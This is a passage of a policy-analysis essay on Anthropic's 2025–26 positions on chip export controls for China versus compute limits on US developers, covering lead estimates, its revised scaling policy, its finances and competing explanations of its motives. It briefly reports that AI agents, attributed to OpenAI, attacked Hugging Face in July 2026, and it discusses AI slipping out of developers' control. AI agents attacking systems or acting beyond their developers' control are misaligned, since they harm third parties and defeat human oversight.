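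The political context makes the procedural failures more serious. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. This does not prove that Commerce acted out of revenge, but a published standard and an independent test would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

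### Export controls as a way to discipline AI companies

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, sees the affair as an example of a long-standing problem with such controls. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that weak controls let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while excessive ones cut off the sales that fund the next generation of products and push buyers towards foreign substitutes. He lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites, encryption and semiconductors as earlier examples. He doubts that a technical fix like Anthropic's new classifier can be permanent. He would prefer that the United States develop technology faster, but this would not address the danger of the technology itself.

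The risk of driving customers away is probably greater for models than for advanced chips. Huawei cannot soon replace Nvidia's output, but a company that loses access to Fable can switch to a Chinese open-weight model the same day, with somewhat worse results. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios, in *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, that the threat of a sudden cutoff was "a big advantage to open models". The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

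Officials nevertheless came to treat the export order as a useful precedent. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at [its] disposal" to limit a model's spread.

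Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further in October. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption, one of Reinsch's examples of controls that encouraged foreign competitors. He also said Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

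Michael's remark is hard to reconcile with the official's description of the order as a reluctant last resort. Export law is supposed to restrict technology because of what a foreign recipient might do with it. If officials also use the law to secure cooperation at home, a developer that declines to join the voluntary system may face a licence requirement without having broken any AI safety rule.

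## Does the case for limiting China's compute also support limits at home?

Anthropic's argument for chip controls starts from the claim that computing power largely determines how capable AI models become, and therefore how dangerous. Since that claim also applies to American developers, Anthropic needs a reason for wanting to limit compute in China but not in the United States.

### The parity argument

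The case for treating the two countries alike has four premises.

1. More compute lets a developer build more dangerous AI.
2. Governments can count advanced chips and limit who gets them.
3. Neither Chinese nor American developers can show that they would be able to control the most dangerous systems.
4. If a developer could use its compute to build something it can't show it can control, governments have a reason to limit that compute.

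The fourth premise applies regardless of nationality, so governments have a reason to limit the compute of American developers as well as Chinese ones. Stronger reasons against limits could outweigh it, and the limits need not be equally strict for both.

Anthropic relies on the first two premises in its own case for chip controls, and Amodei has come close to stating the third. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he said that before a model's release "there's no way to be sure" what it can do. He also thought it unsafe to assume that very capable models would do exactly what their designers wanted. American models refuse malicious requests far more often than DeepSeek's, but that doesn't show that they will stay under their developers' control, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were American.

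The fourth premise is the controversial one. Anthropic's main worry about China is what an authoritarian government would do with AI that it fully controls, and that worry doesn't depend on this premise. Anthropic can therefore say its China policy follows from a different principle. Or it can accept the premise and argue that something outweighs it at home.

### Who would hold the technology

Amodei defends the difference by pointing to what each government can do to a developer, which is a better argument than the simplest one, that the United States is a democracy and China isn't. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said he could imagine democracies passing laws to restrain their own AI companies, but found it hard to imagine rival nations slowing down. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he described relations between the two countries as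 "Hobbesian international anarchy", meaning that no authority stands above them. Congress can order OpenAI and Anthropic to run the same tests, but it has no power over DeepSeek. On this view, the United States withholds chips from China as a crude substitute for rules it can't impose there.

This is a good reason to treat China more strictly. But it applies much more to the risk of a government misusing AI than to the risk of losing control of AI, which doesn't depend on the form of government. Amodei told the same audience that models acting against human interests could threaten all of humanity.

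Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese lead carries a 20% risk of severe repression and a 10% risk of losing control of AI, while an American lead carries risks of 2% and 5%. Keeping China behind would then reduce the combined risk from about 30% to about 7%. But most of the remaining risk would be loss of control in American laboratories, which denying chips to China does not reduce.

The defence also depends on the laws existing. If Americans can safely have more compute because their government can restrain them, that is a reason to pass those restraints. In 2025 Anthropic asked for disclosure laws, which let a developer train whatever it liked. Amodei has since become less confident that democratic institutions are enough by themselves. In June 2026 he wrote that AI might soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

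### Would China overtake?

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei raised a common objection to American AI laws, that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down, and called it "absolutely correct". According to The Indian Express, he wrote in his September 2026 essay that any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

The objection clearly holds for a permanent ceiling that binds only Americans, because American developers would stop at it and Chinese developers would eventually pass it. Current chip controls are too loose to prevent this. Reaching Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP takes about 320,000 H100s running for 90 days, a little over a third of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

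For milder limits, it matters how much of the American lead they would give up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an IFP estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should be worth a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets China close about half of that gap, leaving a lead of six or seven months.

Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months on these figures. Giving up 10% of their compute would cut American developers' lead by about two weeks. Giving up half would cut it by about three months, or half of the present lead, and giving up three-quarters would eliminate it.

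That calculation assumes that China would gain as much from copying as it does now. ChinaTalk argues that it would gain less, because Chinese laboratories' progress depends partly on American progress. They distil American models, reuse proven techniques, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies do. If American models improve more slowly, there is less to copy. The article concludes that restricting American developers' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would lose the United States a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. On that basis, it suggests that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China.

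Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also argues that safety rules affect the race too little to matter. It estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. That gives the United States a longer lead than the IFP estimate does, but it also means large cuts would lose more time, since each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by about four to seven months.

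These estimates are less reliable if AI takes over AI research, because the first developer to reach that point could improve faster than its rivals. A three-month delay then might reduce a developer's lead by much more than three months. Even so, the overtaking objection is mainly an argument against strict limits that apply to only one country. It also weakens as export controls succeed, since the fewer chips China has, the more American developers can slow down without being overtaken. For someone who accepts the parity argument, chip controls are therefore partly a way to make domestic limits practical.

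Some advocates of a pause accept a version of the objection. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". An older essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, argues that a well-enforced global pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware could reduce risk significantly, but that a pause on large training runs in the West alone is more ambiguous.

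### What officials don't know

Amodei's June 2026 essay mentions an idea he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated economic trade-offs. Officials setting a domestic cap could choose a number too high to have any effect, or one low enough to prevent a useful medical model that posed no danger. Amodei also said in 2025 that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it. An official who picks a ceiling years in advance would know even less than the model's developers.

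But chip controls require the same kind of guess. Officials had to decide how fast a chip could be and still be sold to China, and how many chips a middle-tier country could buy, without knowing what anyone would build with them. Some of the guesses were poor, as Anthropic argued when it called the H20 a loophole. It asked for better numbers rather than concluding that the government knew too little to control chips.

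As MIRI argues, the main reason to limit compute at all is that officials can't tell in advance which models would be dangerous. If they could, they could forbid only those models.

The Hayekian point is stronger when it concerns what people lose from a limit. When the US government stops a sale to a Chinese company, it largely ignores what Chinese users lose. When it stops an American training run, it has to weigh the medicines, jobs and revenue its own citizens lose, and it is bad at estimating them. This justifies more care with domestic limits, but it is a weaker argument for Anthropic's alternatives to a cap. The agency Anthropic proposed in November 2026 would have to decide which abilities are dangerous and whether a company's safeguards match them, which takes more knowledge than counting chips.

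### Limiting pace instead of quantity

By late 2026 Anthropic no longer opposed all limits on American training, but it disagreed with advocates of caps about what to limit. Amodei thinks the danger comes from AI abilities improving faster than safeguards. A fixed cap would stop a large developer even if its safeguards were keeping up, while allowing a small developer with inadequate safeguards to continue.

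He can also say that he would still limit the quantity of China's compute because the American government has better tools for regulating AI at home. An American agency can inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, test its models and check when it starts using them for research. It can't do that in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, but it can stop chips from going there.

Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research and development, which doesn't require anyone to agree that a particular model is safe. He also likes waiting periods. Based on its modelling, his group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar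 work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model.

Pace limits are the most consistent of Anthropic's answers, because supporting them means accepting the parity argument's conclusion in a different form. American developers would face a real restriction on training, for the reason given in the parity argument. But pace limits can't explain Anthropic's position in 2025, when it wasn't asking for any.

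### Forecasts abroad, evidence at home

In 2025 Anthropic also wanted much stronger grounds for acting at home than abroad. It supported denying chips to China because of what AI might be able to do in a year or two. It would accept mandatory testing for American developers only if there was evidence that their models posed critical risks.

| Measure | Date | Grounds that Anthropic or Amodei gave or required |
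|---|---|---|
| Denying China advanced chips | 2025 | A forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 |
| A US–China agreement to pause | Early 2025 | A truly convincing demonstration of danger to civilisation |
| Mandatory testing at home | March 2025 | Evidence of critical national security risks |
| Mandatory testing and blocking power at home | June 2026 | Hacking abilities that models had already shown |
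| Waiting period at home | November 2026 | A forecast that models may soon build their own successors |

A difference in standards isn't automatically unfair, because cheaper measures need less evidence to justify them. If a measure costs $10 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion in damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%. If it costs $100 billion, the chance has to be above 10%.

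Cost doesn't explain Anthropic's standards of evidence, though. Denying China chips was expensive, since three Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s in a single quarter. Testing was probably much cheaper, and Anthropic was already doing it voluntarily. On cost alone, mandatory testing would have needed less evidence than denying chips.

Reversibility is a better explanation. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei was less immediately worried about Chinese companies that rent chips from American providers, because the provider can cut them off at once. A company that owns enough chips can make "model after model". Governments have good reason to act on a forecast because they can approve a refused sale later, as happened with the H20 within about three months, but can't recall chips already exported.

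Amodei also argued that laws are hard to change, so a bad testing law would be hard to undo. But legislators can give a law an expiry date. Mistakes with models can be much harder to undo, because nobody can recall weights that a company has published, and losing control of a very capable system might be permanent. A company can usually make up the time it spends testing a model before release. So reversibility supports early testing at home as well as early action on chips. It gives less support to a strict domestic cap, because a country that loses its lead may not get it back.

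The other possible justification is that the two kinds of limits burden different people. A government normally owes its own citizens and companies reasons, hearings and appeals before it restricts them. Foreign companies have no comparable claim to buy American chips, and US export law reflects this by letting BIS issue rules without public comment. Most people would accept some difference in treatment.

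Because domestic limits fall on American companies rather than an adversary, they can justify better procedures, such as a right of appeal, but not waiting for proof of danger before requiring a test. Anthropic also supported rationing chips to dozens of countries that were not adversaries, partly because their chips might reach China. And if the government doesn't test American models, the public carries the risk. A person harmed by an untested model has as much claim on the government's attention as the company that built it.

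The gap had narrowed by November 2026, because the waiting period rests on a forecast, much like denying China chips did. In early 2025 Amodei had told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to produce evidence of the danger. He now had some of that evidence and was willing to act before he had the rest.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Anthropic's best reply to the parity argument may be that chip controls are themselves a safety policy. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by going faster, which leaves less time to be careful, or by holding its rival back, which widens the gap without using up that time. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe, though he added that this might be futile.

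The plan would work only if American companies took the six months, and the lead over China doesn't give any one of them room to do so. Suppose the United States is 24 months ahead of China, but company A is only two months ahead of company B. If A waits six months, B overtakes it after two, and B then has the most capable model in the world, with B's safeguards. China is still far behind, but A has given up its position and slowed the frontier by at most two months.

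Congress could solve this problem by making both companies wait. Amodei said in the same interview that a law would bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI equally. His argument for a lead over China therefore supports a domestic limit, because competition between American companies would otherwise probably use up the time that chip controls provide.

#### The February 2026 change on pausing

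Anthropic's own safety policy illustrates the problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped that commitment. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

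GovAI describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem. The risk from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, so if Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others continued, less responsible companies might take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

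People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post explaining the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. A commenter quoted an earlier text that promised to delay development "if needed" and thought it would be odd to read that as depending on what other groups did. Both can be right, because many readers reasonably took the policy for a firm promise even though it had an escape clause.

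The change supports half of Anthropic's theory, because close competition did make a company less willing to promise caution. But American developers were already several months ahead of China at the time, and that lead was not enough to keep the pledge in place. Anthropic's reasoning was about all frontier developers, including its American competitors, and a longer lead over China would not have changed what those competitors did.

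#### What would count as spending the lead

A delay uses up some of the American lead only if it makes dangerous abilities arrive later than they otherwise would. Holding a finished model back from customers doesn't delay those abilities, because the company can still use the model to build the next one. For this reason, ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing. It thinks they would probably preserve the lead, and might widen it, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to copy. Release delays can still prevent misuse by customers, but they don't give researchers much more time before the next level of capability.

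Amodei's example of six months out of a 24-month lead is a quarter of the lead, and a quarter of the present lead of six or seven months is about seven weeks. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks looks close to that. But research continued in the meantime, and Lifland's model estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. By the same model, the company's 14-day waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay it by about two months, a little more than a quarter of the lead.

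So the legal waiting period would roughly match the proportion Amodei suggested in 2025, while the voluntary measures so far fall well short of it. Whether a quarter of the lead is enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, much longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. If he is right, even using the whole 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for would not be enough.

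### Four hypothetical cases

The cases in the table differ by one fact at a time, to make the positions easier to compare. Anthropic has not addressed every case, so the table shows what its stated positions imply.

| Case | Parity argument | Anthropic in 2025 | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is 24 months behind | Stricter limits at home, since they cost less | Spend some of the lead on safety, but no law to require it | Waiting periods and capability levels, which an agency could tighten |
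| China accepts a verified cap | Accept a cap on both countries | Unlikely without overwhelming evidence of danger | Agree on speed, but keep export controls |
| A democracy with no safety rules wants chips | Withhold them, or attach safety conditions | Sell, if the chips are secure against diversion | Sell within a coalition that shares safety standards |
| A US developer fails its tests | Limit its training, and perhaps everyone's | It must publish the result but may release the model | The government may block release, internal use or training |

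In the first case, the objection that China would overtake the US nearly disappears. American developers could wait a year and still be a year ahead. Anyone who opposed domestic limits only because of China should now support them. Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes a future much like this one, in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and China doesn't reach similar abilities until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects this to give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. But the lead is still growing in that scenario. If American companies were using it to be more cautious, it should be shrinking or at least growing more slowly.

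A verified Chinese cap is the hardest case for Anthropic. Suppose both countries agree to a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP and inspectors can check it. That removes the usual reason for refusing a domestic cap, which is that China could overtake the United States by training larger models. But American developers would reach the ceiling first and then wait while Chinese developers caught up. An equal cap would reduce the danger of losing control of AI, but the United States would lose its lead. Anthropic would have to decide which danger is worse, and it can avoid that decision as long as China refuses to agree.

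Anthropic's recent statements suggest it would look for a middle course. Amodei supports talks on a speed limit while keeping export controls, which would slow both countries and leave China behind. Beijing has an obvious reason to refuse, since it would accept a limit and get no chips in return. Xi Jinping called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. The blogger Scott Alexander has asked Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound all the relevant parties, a request that Zvi Mowshowitz repeats in his newsletter, thezvi. Amodei's answer would indicate whether he has objections to a cap that are unrelated to China. He probably does, since he also gives AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely as reasons not to pause.

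The case of a democracy with no safety rules tests whether Anthropic cares about the type of government or the danger of the models. In 2025 it cared mostly about the type of government and smuggling. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that middle-tier countries could have very large numbers of chips if the companies hosting them guaranteed that they weren't working for China. He didn't mention how carefully those companies would train their own models. His June 2026 essay goes further, proposing a coalition of democracies that shares chips freely among its members, coordinates rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rejects AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they were prepared to meet its standards.

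That is close to what the parity argument supports, because access to chips would partly depend on safety. It would also be awkward for the United States, which, when Amodei wrote the essay, had no federal law requiring the tests he wanted. A country seeking chips could fairly ask why it had to adopt rules that the United States had not adopted itself.

Anthropic's domestic position changed substantially. Under its 2025 position, a developer whose model failed its tests would have had to publish the result, but could still have released the model unless its own safety framework ruled that out. Under the November 2026 proposal, officials could stop the training run. Other developers would carry on, however, and the parity argument may require limits on them too. If the model failed because of a weakness in methods that every company uses, the others have no better claim to be in control. Amodei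 accepted something similar after the Hugging Face attack, when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

An American developer whose model failed the tests would still keep its chips. It could fix the problem, train another model in the same data centre and try again. A Chinese developer could not buy the chips even if its model passed the same tests, because it would still answer to the Chinese government.

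## Conviction, commercial interest or political feasibility: three explanations

Anthropic's arguments for limiting China's computing power but not its own could be sound even if they aren't why it took that position. Its leaders may have asked for what they believed in, or for what was good for the company. They may also have wanted strict limits at home but waited to ask for them until they had some chance of getting them. All three explanations can be partly true, so the record is most useful where their predictions differ.

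### Conviction

If conviction explains the contrast, we would expect Anthropic's leaders to have held their views before the company had much to gain from them, and to have kept them when doing so cost it money.

Clark and Amodei have held their views on chips for years. Three years before Anthropic existed, Clark contributed to the report that identified compute as a key factor in AI misuse. In July 2023, a few months after the company launched Claude, Amodei urged a Senate subcommittee to secure the supply of AI chips and the machines that make them. When he wrote his DeepSeek essay in January 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion, and it had not yet signed its largest chip contracts. But DeepSeek was already a competitor, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in the essay's argument even then.

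The clearest case of Anthropic giving up revenue over China came on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed Claude to any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China. Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic said it was worried that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate.

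An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic put it at "several hundred million dollars". Both figures come from the company. Its revenue was running at just over $5 billion a year when it announced the ban, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would be 4% to 6% of that. The loss is substantial, but at its 2025 pace of growth the company could replace it in about two weeks.

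The ban also had a business purpose. Anthropic wrote that Chinese-owned customers could use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American companies. A company that cared only about profit might give up 5% of its revenue to make its main product harder to copy. OpenAI's products, like Anthropic's, were already unavailable inside China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), so the rule on ownership set Anthropic apart. The ban is only slightly better evidence for conviction than for commercial interest.

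Anthropic took a bigger risk in its dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports that Amodei refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. He objected that the proposed contract did almost nothing to prevent Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but the company warned investors of possible "material revenue losses", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Although the dispute wasn't about chips or AI laws, it shows that Amodei was willing to defy the government over a principle.

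Amodei has also set principles aside. In the same week as the ban on Chinese-owned customers, Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round that included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Amodei had earlier worried about taking money from authoritarian countries. In a memo to employees, quoted in a Greek report on the funding round, he accepted that the company needed Middle Eastern capital and wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Five months after the funding round, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, largely because competitors might not pause. The company seems willing to make sacrifices for its convictions unless they would cause it to fall behind other frontier developers.

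### Commercial interest

A company guided by commercial interest should favour limits on its competitors and resist limits on itself, more strongly the more money it has at stake.

Chip controls suit Anthropic because they slow down Chinese laboratories that sell cheaper models. In a passage on national security, Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the aim was for American frontier developers to "remain dominant". On this issue, Anthropic's commercial interest coincides with the national interest.

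The controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. IAPS estimates that the January 2026 rule would have let China buy up to 890,000 H200s. That is close to the one million Google chips that Anthropic arranged to buy in October 2025 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*).

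The benefit is mostly indirect. The H200 is an older chip, and the same rule made exporters certify that American customers would face no delay. But chips for China and chips for Anthropic compete for much the same factories and memory. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, Anthropic told investors that export controls had already affected how the world's chip supply is allocated. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) adds that Anthropic expected further changes could affect the price of computing power but didn't say whether they would raise or lower it.

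Domestic limits are different. Anthropic has promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing power, much of it whether or not it uses the chips. The table lists the commitments in a draft prospectus from September 2026, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Largely non-cancelable |
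| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | Owed regardless of use |
| Amazon | $110 billion by April 2036 | Owed regardless of use |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Non-cancelable unless Microsoft breaks the contract |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not reported |

Of the $518 billion total, $414 billion (about 80%) was non-cancelable or owed regardless of use. By 2 November the total had grown to $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within a year, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

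How much a cap would hurt Anthropic depends on its type. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on computing, at least $5.9 billion of it on training, research and internal use. A cap on single training runs would restrict part of this work, but Anthropic could rent the spare capacity to customers who were already waiting for it. A cap on total compute would be worse, because Anthropic might have to pay Google for chips it could not legally use.

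Its shareholders would bear that loss. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion. It raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, and the shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. If a domestic cap cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the founders would lose about $15 billion.

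Anthropic became bolder about domestic rules during 2026, although its commercial interests should have made it more cautious. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted its draft listing papers on 1 June, and nine days later it proposed giving the government the power to block its models. In September, as the company prepared to sell shares, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In October Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A cynic could fairly reply that Amodei proposed a power to halt training only on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, but investors had known about the June and September proposals for months.

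#### Would the 2026 proposals cost Anthropic as much as its rivals?

A more careful commercial explanation is that Anthropic supports rules that would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Mandatory testing and risk reports fit this explanation well, because Anthropic already does much of the work and a competitor that does less would have to do more to comply.

Commercial interest is a poor explanation for Anthropic's support for letting officials block AI models. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If officials took a model that brings in a third of that revenue off the market for 30 days, the company would lose about $1.8 billion. A similar order might cost Google a similar amount, but Google has large businesses outside AI models, while Anthropic depends mainly on Claude.

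A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay Anthropic's work on getting AI to improve AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that this work is the core of the business, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at it. The rule would bind all frontier developers, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily fall behind OpenAI or Google, but a developer that relied less on its own models would lose less time. The waiting period would probably set Anthropic back at least as much as its closest rivals.

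He also notes that Anthropic told investors it would not slow the frontier by itself, apart from admitting outside evaluators. One would expect this both from a company protecting its market position and from one that believes a lone pause would achieve nothing, so it doesn't help much to decide between the two explanations.

All these proposals may also be good advertising. Business customers may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution, and calling for strict laws reinforces that reputation. But this explanation is weak without evidence that customers respond to such proposals, because it could explain any safety proposal, including ones that would badly hurt the company.

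### Political feasibility

Amodei says disclosure laws and export controls "felt like all that was possible". If so, we would expect Anthropic to have wanted stricter domestic rules earlier, asked for as much as politicians would accept, and asked for more once they became receptive.

There is some evidence that Anthropic wanted more. In his July 2023 testimony, Amodei recommended requiring new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release. By March 2025 Anthropic had narrowed its request and would accept mandatory testing only if evidence of critical national security risks appeared, even though it had just reported that its newest model was better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. A less receptive government may explain part of this change but probably not all of it, since Anthropic had already asked California to weaken SB 1047 in 2024, before President Trump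 returned to office.

The state laws of 2025 count against Amodei's account. New York's original bill would have banned the release of some dangerous models, and California's early draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits, so both went beyond disclosure. Clark criticised the New York bill, and Anthropic didn't ask California to restore the audits. Both states passed weaker laws, which suggests the political limits were real, but Anthropic did little to test them.

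On chips, Anthropic often asked for policies the administration didn't want. It defended the Diffusion Rule's country caps about two weeks before the administration withdrew the rule, and it opposed sales of the H200 six days before President Trump allowed them. Many members of Congress agreed with Anthropic, so these requests had some chance of success. But a company that asked only for what the White House would accept would not have made them.

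Three events in 2026 allow a comparison of dates:

- **June.** Claude Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks, and an executive order had just set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Amodei wrote that policymakers were "unusually open" to action, partly because of a public backlash against unregulated AI. He asked for compulsory testing and blocking power, which was still far more than Washington was considering.
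- **September.** AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei called for a slowdown with little sign that the White House would support one, and President Trump rejected it.
- **November.** METR had found that AI was nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress, and Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Investors were worried about a Democratic crackdown on AI, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Amodei then asked for the waiting period and the power to halt training.

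In June and November, new evidence and a political opening came close together, so either could explain the new request. September helps separate the two explanations, because Amodei asked for more when there was new evidence of danger but no comparable opening. Political feasibility therefore explains why Anthropic asked for little in 2025 better than it explains when the company started asking for more.

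### Other companies and groups

The table places other actors by their position on two kinds of limits. Several have changed their minds, so the dates matter.

| | Wants binding limits on US developers | Has not made binding limits a demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants strict chip controls on China** | Anthropic (from June 2026); advocates of compute caps (2025–26); Microsoft (2023 and 2025); OpenAI, in part (autumn 2026) | Anthropic (2025) |
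| **Opposes strict chip controls or wants looser ones** | Some critics of the race with China come close | Nvidia (2025); the Trump White House (on the H20 and H200) |

Nvidia's position closely follows its sales. It opposed export controls that lost it customers in China, and a domestic cap would lose it customers in the United States as well. It did not signal that it might accept some export limits until its data-centre revenue from China had fallen to almost nothing. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had led its campaign against controls, left the company in mid-November 2026.

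OpenAI is a good comparison because its commercial interests are nearly the same as Anthropic's. It backed the three chip bills in November 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Altman had also echoed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. Supporting a slowdown isn't the same as supporting a law, so OpenAI only partly shares Anthropic's position. But the two close competitors moved in the same direction within a few months, which suggests that at least part of the change can be explained without Anthropic's unusual history and values. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out, gave both companies new reasons to worry.

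In May 2023, Microsoft proposed that the government license the development of the most capable models. In November 2025, it backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Microsoft buys many of those chips, so its support for the bill fits the commercial explanation well. Its 2023 proposal fits less well, though a large company can afford a licence more easily than a startup can.

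Advocates of compute caps want limits at home and often want to withhold chips from countries without similar limits. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty and Senator Sanders's March 2026 bill would both do this. Most of these advocates have no AI models or chips to sell, so their position shows that fear of the technology can be reason enough to want both kinds of limit. Unlike Anthropic, they would apply the same rule to democracies and dictatorships.

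Almost nobody clearly opposes chip controls while demanding binding limits on American developers. Ding thinks tighter chip controls would damage cooperation with China, but his reply to Anthropic's May 2026 paper is mainly about US-China competition. The Cairo Review essay objects to how general worries about AI became a policy against China. That objection hints at rules for everyone, but the essay doesn't propose a domestic cap.

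### Which evidence separates the explanations

Anthropic's best-known positions of 2025 fit all three explanations, so they are weak evidence of motive. A company would have supported chip controls if it feared Chinese authoritarianism, feared Chinese competition, or wanted a policy with support in both parties. Disclosure laws were a reasonable first step for people unsure of the risks, added little burden for a company that already published its tests, and were achievable in California.

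The following observations are more informative:

| Observation | Conviction | Commercial interest | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred Chinese-owned customers in September 2025 | Fits | Fits in part | No prediction |
| Took Qatari money and dropped the pause pledge | Fits badly | Fits | No prediction |
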